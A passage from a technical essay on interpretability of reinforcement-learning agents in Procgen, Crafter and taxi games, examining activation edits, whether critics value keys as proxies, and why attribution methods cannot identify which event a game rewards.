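Surprisingly, the agent can still find its way after such a crude edit. The proposed explanation is that activations are less negative late in the game, so raising them makes the network act as if it had already collected the blue key. This fits the switch to the green key but not the switch to the red key, which should need a larger increase in layer 4a and instead came from a decrease. The student suggests that the signal might wrap around at the extremes, and admits that it is hard to predict which number will lead to which object.

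To test the idea of spatial gating, the student then set the activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. The agent avoided those regions, even though the walls were unchanged and it could still walk anywhere. When the student zeroed the activations in three arms, the agent went to the remaining one every time. Zero is also a normal value for these activations, whereas most of the successful edits to a single position needed values beyond 99.9% of those seen in play.

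Many networks set negative activations to zero before the next layer uses them. If that happened here, replacing a negative activation with zero would change nothing. The edit's success implies that later layers use the negative activations, or that the edited regions also contained positive activations that affected the result.

This edit controls where the agent goes, not which object it pursues. When the student shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided the edited arm. Editing just 13 of the layer's 32 channels worked every time, and leaving out one of them lowered the success rate by up to 25%. The student reports that subtracting the activations for a particular object, as the maze team had done for cheese, worked much less well.

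These results come mostly from one saved copy of one network. The broad pattern also appeared in other copies from the same training run, but the roles of individual channels changed.

### Unneeded keys in Heist

In the maze with four arms, the agent also showed a preference like the one in Keys and Chests. Without locks, the keys are useless and the agent could go straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. The detour lowers the value only slightly, by about 1% for ten extra steps.

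In training, however, a blue key in the maze always meant that the agent had to open a lock before it could reach the gem. The network may have treated the gem as locked because a blue key was present, and the agent may have taken the key to reach the gem. The network may equally have learned to go for blue keys under any circumstances, which would produce the same route.

The published summary of the thesis mentions the value estimate only as an output of the final layer and reports no measurements of it. Measurements would have been useful because channel 18 looks like something a critic could use. For an agent that almost always wins, the value depends almost entirely on how many steps remain, and the channel's average tracks how much of the level is left. If the critic uses this signal, adding 4.8 to layer 4a should raise the value estimate as well as send the agent to the green key.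 Testing this would only require recording the value estimate on each run.

### Comparing a useful key with a surplus key

Keys and Chests allows a more direct test of how the critic values a key. Researchers can add the same key to two mazes, one where it can open another chest and one where it can't, and compare how much the value estimate rises.

In the simplest version, the agent holds one key in every frame. The maze has either one or four chests, with or without another key. The table compares the number of chests the agent can still open with a critic's prediction based only on the number of keys. Both are in units of one chest's reward, without discounting.

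| Chests | Another key in the maze? | Chests it can open | Critic that follows keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Four | No | 1 | 1 |
| One | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| One | No | 1 | 1 |

With four chests, the extra key adds 1 in both columns. With one chest, it should add nothing, but it still adds 1 for a critic that follows keys. Comparing these two increases cancels any direct effect of the chest pictures on the estimate, as long as that effect is the same with and without the extra key.

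Using four chests keeps half of the frames close to training. Each opened chest removes one key and one chest, so a level that starts with three keys and six chests later has one key and four chests. A level can also start with two keys and four chests. The frames with one chest are unavoidably unfamiliar because the training levels never have more keys than chests.

If the estimate rises only for the useful key, it depends on what the key can open. An agent with such a critic that still collected every key would be pursuing the wrong goal despite having a correct critic, a case Langosco and colleagues warn about. If the estimate rises equally for both keys, the critic has learned keys as a proxy, and the actor's behaviour is consistent with that. If it rises for neither, the estimate must depend on something else, perhaps the chests or the inventory.

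If the critic's estimate rose for a surplus key, but by less than for a needed one, the result would be harder to interpret. The critic might partly take the chests into account, or the unfamiliar frames might disturb it. Repeating the test on an agent trained with surplus keys in some levels would help, because learning the difference would have improved its critic's predictions during training. If that critic's estimate also rose for surplus keys, the test would probably be at fault.

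A surplus key slightly lowers the reward this agent will actually collect, because the agent wastes time on such keys and sometimes gets stuck afterwards. A perfectly accurate critic would therefore lower its estimate slightly in response to a surplus key, rather than leave it unchanged. This small drop would be the best sign that the critic predicts this agent's results, but the original agent had no surplus keys to learn this from.

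In Heist, one could paste the blue key back into a frame from after the agent has opened the blue lock. This should leave the true value about the same or slightly lower. The comparison should use a key of the same colour before and after its lock opens, because these networks can be very sensitive to colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

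Neither comparison seems to have been published, though both are simple enough that somebody may have tried them. The closest projects change which outcomes are rewarded and then look at the agent's behaviour. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports that retraining only a few weights can reveal small groups of weights that determine which rewards an agent maximizes. *Searching for Goals*, which describes the same project, identifies the agent as a transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft.

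In *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, a small agent picks up coloured keys on a 4 by 4 grid. Training alternates quickly between periods when the purple key is worth almost 1 point and the others 0.1, and periods when the blue key is worth the most. By the end of each period, the agent usually earned 0.90 to 0.95 points. Here the keys themselves give reward, so the results cannot be used to separate a key's usefulness from a preference for keys.

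Alternating which key colour is rewarded would allow a different test of the critic, which was a separate network from the actor in that project. The game looks the same in both kinds of period, so the correct value estimate for a frame with a blue key straight ahead depends only on which colour has recently been rewarded. Running the critic on the same frames at the end of each period would show whether its estimates change with the reward. The project saved copies of the actor at those points, but not of the critic.

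## Whether attributing value to features can identify the reward

If two events always happen together in training, rewarding either one produces the same network, so attribution, feature visualization and editing cannot show which event was rewarded. CoinRun also has only one reward, so studies of it did not involve dividing a value estimate between different rewards.

### Two games that train the same network

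Imagine two versions of CoinRun with identical levels. The coin game pays 10 points when the character touches the coin, and the wall game pays 10 points when it touches the wall behind the coin. In every training level, the character touches both in the same step, and the level then ends. Now train one agent on each game, with the same starting weights and the same random seed:

1. Both networks receive the same first image and output the same probabilities, so the same random draw picks the same action.
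2. Both games respond with the same next image. Cobbe and colleagues note that actions have deterministic outcomes in all the Procgen games.
3. The reward is the same number at every step: 0 until the character reaches the coin and the wall, and then 10.
4. The two batches of experience are therefore identical, and PPO makes the same change to the weights.
5. The next batch starts from equal weights, so the same reasoning applies until training ends.

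In symbols, each update has the form

$$\theta_{n+1} = U\big(\theta_n,\; D(\theta_n, \xi_n),\; \xi_n\big)$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after $n$ updates, $D$ for the batch of experience, $\xi_n$ for the random numbers, and $U$ for the training algorithm. The reward rule enters only through the numbers in $D$, which are the same in both games.

Attribution computes contributions from a network and some frames, so the same network and frames give the same contributions. The same is true of visualizations and edits. A method that identified the coin as the source of reward in the coin game would therefore also identify it in the wall game, where the coin is not the source. The contributions may still accurately describe how both networks compute their estimates.

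### What the argument assumes

The identical random seed is convenient but not essential. In practice, two runs with the same seed can drift apart because of tiny rounding differences. But each possible run is equally likely in both games, so a given network is equally likely to come from either. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{coin game} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{wall game} \mid \theta)} = \frac{P(\theta \mid \text{coin game})}{P(\theta \mid \text{wall game})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin game})}{P(\text{wall game})}$$

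and the first fraction on the right is 1. Someone who considered the two games equally likely beforehand should still do so after studying a thousand of these networks.

The assumption that the two events always coincide matters much more. If the character jumps over the coin and hits the wall above it, it earns 10 points in the wall game and nothing in the coin game, and the two networks can differ from then on. How much that difference reveals depends on how differently the games train their agents. Suppose that coins are out of place in 2% of training levels, and that 90% of agents from the coin game then learn to go for a moved coin, compared with 5% of agents from the wall game (the 90% and 5% are invented). An agent from the coin game is then 18 times as likely to go for a moved coin as one from the wall game. If coins never move in training, the two percentages are equal, and going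 for a moved coin is no evidence of which game trained the agent.

To estimate such percentages, an analyst would need a list of candidate reward rules and would have to train agents under each one. Agents may also keep relying on a proxy when training includes only a few exceptions to it. Langosco and colleagues found that their maze agents kept using the top-right corner as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. An analyst who watched one of these agents could easily conclude that the reward was for reaching the corner.

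The two networks end up the same as long as the events coincide in the agent's own experience, even if they occur separately in places the agent never reaches. Langosco and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. This method can't always tell two reward functions apart, either because the observed situations never distinguish them or because one is a rescaled version of the other. Scale is also hard to recover from Procgen networks because the standard settings normalize rewards, so a coin worth 1 point should train nearly the same network as a coin worth 10.

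An analyst who has the game's code can look up the reward rule. Without the code, even a complete training log would not be enough to identify the rule, because every reward in it arrives while the character is touching both the coin and the wall. The analyst could instead answer the question without a network by moving the coin away from the wall, walking the character to it and checking whether the game gives a reward.

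Running the trained network on the altered level shows what the network responds to, but not which event was rewarded. The networks from the two games are identical, so if one runs past the moved coin to the wall, the other does too. This behavior is goal misgeneralization in the coin game but earns the full reward in the wall game. The same applies to the critic, whose estimates in the test with 950 images depended on the end of the level and not on the coin. Anyone who inferred the reward from those estimates would have picked the wrong event.

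### Working backwards from value to reward

A value function does contain some information about when rewards arrive. For an accurate critic, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the following state, on average. Rearranging gives an implied reward:

$$\hat{r}_t = V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the implied reward is close to 0 along the way, because the value estimate rises just enough to offset the discount. Right before the character touches the coin, an accurate estimate is 10 points. The level then ends and no further reward follows, so the implied reward is 10. The calculation shows when the reward arrives, but not whether the coin or the wall earns it, because the character touches both at that moment.

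On altered levels, the formula can produce rewards that the game never gave. In the invented example of a character walking through the end wall, the fall in the critic's estimate would produce a reward about a quarter the size of the coin's. The formula depends on an accurate critic, and training doesn't guarantee accuracy on levels unlike those the agent has seen.

### Games with more than one reward

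The second limit is specific to games like CoinRun. If a game has several kinds of reward, its value function is a sum

$$V(s) = \sum_j V_j(s)$$

where $V_j$ is the expected discounted reward from source $j$. Tracing value to reward would then require a table with a row for each feature and a column for each source. A critic with a single output provides only the sum, so attribution gives the total for each row but does not divide it between the columns. In CoinRun, the table has just one column, so there was nothing to divide.

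The descriptions by Cobbe and colleagues suggest that five other Procgen games are the same in this respect:

| What gives a reward | Games |
|---|---|
| One event, at the end of the level | CoinRun, Heist, Jumper, Leaper, Maze, Ninja |
| One kind of event, which can happen repeatedly | Plunder |
| Smaller rewards on the way and a larger one for finishing | BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber, Miner |
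| Rewards and penalties on the way and a large reward for finishing | FruitBot |
| Not fully described | Dodgeball, StarPilot |

In Climber, the character climbs platforms and collects stars. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), each star is worth 1 point and completing the level is worth 10, for a total between 10 and 17. The level is complete once the character has all the stars, so each star counts towards both rewards, which makes Climber a hard first test of whether attributing value to features can identify the reward.

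FruitBot is a better choice because different objects give different rewards. The player steers a robot through gaps in walls. Fruit gives a reward, other objects give a larger penalty, and reaching the end gives a large reward. Suppose these are $+1$, $-4$ and $+10$. A non-fruit object that the robot hits 15% of the time lowers the value by 0.6. If hitting a wall ends the level, a narrow gap where the robot crashes 6% of the time lowers the value by the same amount, ignoring discounting and any fruit beyond the gap. An attribution display could show $-0.6$ in both cases, although one is an expected penalty and the other is a lower chance of finishing. In CoinRun, a hazard can lower the value only by making the agent less likely to reach the coin or by delaying it.

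The implied reward would help separate the sources of reward, because fruit, other objects and the end of the level usually come at different moments. If the critic is accurate, the implied reward averaged over many pickups should be close to $+1$ for fruit and $-4$ for other objects. These averages would show which events are rewarded or penalized on ordinary levels, but not how much each kind of reward contributes to a value estimate made 50 steps earlier. To find that, one could train a critic with a separate output for each kind of reward and apply integrated gradients to each output.

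The 2020 CoinRun study released networks trained on all 16 Procgen games, along with attribution displays like the one for CoinRun. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the FruitBot network. Zhang and colleagues studied FruitBot, but they trained their own agents, and their clusters mostly describe where the robot is relative to walls and gaps.

### Altering a state in Crafter

The closest test of a critic with several reward sources is in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026). Naderi, Akherati and Chen trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. Each gain in health adds 0.1, and each loss subtracts 0.1.

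Naderi and colleagues changed only one or two things in a game state and compared the critic's estimates. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 95.61% of cases, the estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe present than with either or both missing. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. The critic therefore responds to whether the agent can collect an object, not just to whether the object is in view.

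These percentages measure how often the estimates match an ordering that the researchers wrote down in advance, based on the game's rules. They counted any estimate that broke the ordering as a failure of the critic, never as evidence that the game might reward something else. The test is useful for checking a critic against a known reward, but it would not identify an unknown one.

The results for water show that a rise in the critic's value estimate can have several sources. Naderi and colleagues measured how the estimate changed when they added water to the agent's surroundings. It rose in 82.25% of cases, and by more when the agent was thirsty and in poor health than in the three comparison states. This is sensible, but because the critic outputs only a sum, the rise could reflect the points for regaining health, the avoided penalties for losing more, or a better chance of living long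 enough to earn other achievements.

The sign of an estimate can still be informative, because an accurate critic can output a negative value only if the game deducts points for something. In Crafter, 69.0% of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava, which ends the game at once without any penalty for lost health. Just before that, the estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases. An analyst could infer that the game has penalties, but not what they are for.

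### Matching rewards instead of actions

Many saliency methods for game agents look for the parts of an image that the network needs to choose the same action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that this is the wrong target, because agents learn to collect rewards, not to produce particular actions. A car may avoid a collision equally well by steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15, so an explanation that has to reproduce the exact number may include details that make no difference to the outcome. Matching the action can also miss differences that matter. An agent that moves right may be catching one ball or dodging another, and a method that only matches the action cannot distinguish the two.

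They instead look for the parts of the image that the agent needs to get the same reward. A second network produces a mask $m$, which dims each pixel by some amount. The unchanged agent, with policy $\pi$, chooses an action from the masked image, and the game returns the reward for taking that action in the original state. Training maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[-\big(R(s, \pi(s)) - R(s, \pi(m \cdot s))\big)^2\right] - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

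The first term penalizes any change in the reward. The second penalizes large masks, since the mask could otherwise keep the whole image. Gradients cannot pass through the game, so Yang and colleagues train the masking network with PPO. They call the method RL-in-RL.

The main test of RL-in-RL used Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and staying on the right side of the lane, and penalizes obstacles. An action-matching method highlighted the white lines on both sides and the yellow line in the middle. RL-in-RL highlighted only the right white line, unless only the left one was visible. When the researchers removed one line at a time, the agent's reward stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and dropped sharply without the right line. This supports their claim that RL-in-RL finds what the agent needs to earn its reward.

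Yang and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, that the attention to the yellow line is false. They trained another agent without any yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line. But a network may well react to something that was absent from its training. The line may affect the steering without affecting the reward, in which case both methods are correct about different things. They do accept that matching actions helps people predict what an agent will do.

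RL-in-RL doesn't recover the reward either, because it takes $R$ as an input. In the coin game and the wall game, $R$ returns the same numbers on every training level, so the masks would be the same. On levels with moved coins, the masks could differ, but only because the analyst supplied two different reward functions.

The method would also be difficult to apply to CoinRun. On nearly every step the reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so a completely black mask matches it perfectly, and the penalty on large masks pushes the result towards such a mask. Yang and colleagues have a version that compares rewards over several steps, and they show results for 10 steps, but a coin 100 steps away would need a comparison about 100 steps long. The method explains only the actor. It doesn't use the critic's estimates, and the researchers retrain the critic's final layer for the new task.

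### Value weights in a taxi game

Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, do attribute value. The name stands for "Vectorized Reward-based Attribution for Interpretable Learning". Their agent drives a taxi on a small grid, picks up a passenger and takes the passenger to a destination. It learns by deep Q-learning, and a simpler model then approximates its value estimates from 19 features of the state:

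$$\hat{V}(s) = w^\top x_s$$

where $x_s$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. A second version also gives a weight to each pair of features. Averaged over 10 training runs, the highest weight in the simple version belonged to the feature for having the passenger in the taxi. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model identified this as a key subgoal.

That is plausible, but the standard game gives its 20 points for delivering the passenger, not for carrying them. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Kim and colleagues use, and ignoring other rewards and costs, a delivery 16 steps away is worth about 17.0 points and one 8 steps away about 18.5. A taxi that has picked up its passenger is usually closer to the delivery, so the feature should have a high weight even though the pickup itself earns no points. The weight identifies a step that comes before the reward, like collecting a key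 in Heist.

Kim and colleagues instead connect the weight to the 10-point penalty for picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place. We cannot tell from the weight how much each reward contributes, because it is again a total over several sources. If the weight hardly changed in agents trained without the penalty, the delivery would be the better explanation.

Comparing all 19 weights with one another is also risky. The features appear to be five rows, five columns, five passenger locations (including the taxi) and four destinations. Exactly one feature in each group is 1 at any time, and the rest are 0. Adding 3 to every row weight and subtracting 3 from every passenger weight therefore leaves all the estimates unchanged, but can change which feature has the highest weight. Only comparisons within a group are safe, such as comparing the weight for a passenger in the taxi with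 the weight for one waiting at a stop.

The weights may not even describe the game's original rewards. VRAIL uses the fitted values to give the agent extra rewards in the next round of training:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the extra terms cancel except for $-\hat{V}$ at the starting state, if $\hat{V}$ is zero once the episode ends. The best behaviour stays the same, but the true value of each state becomes $V(s) - \hat{V}(s)$. If the fit were perfect, every state would have a value of 0 in the next round. Kim and colleagues refit the weights after each of 20 rounds and describe no correction for this, so the final weights may partly reflect rewards that the method added.
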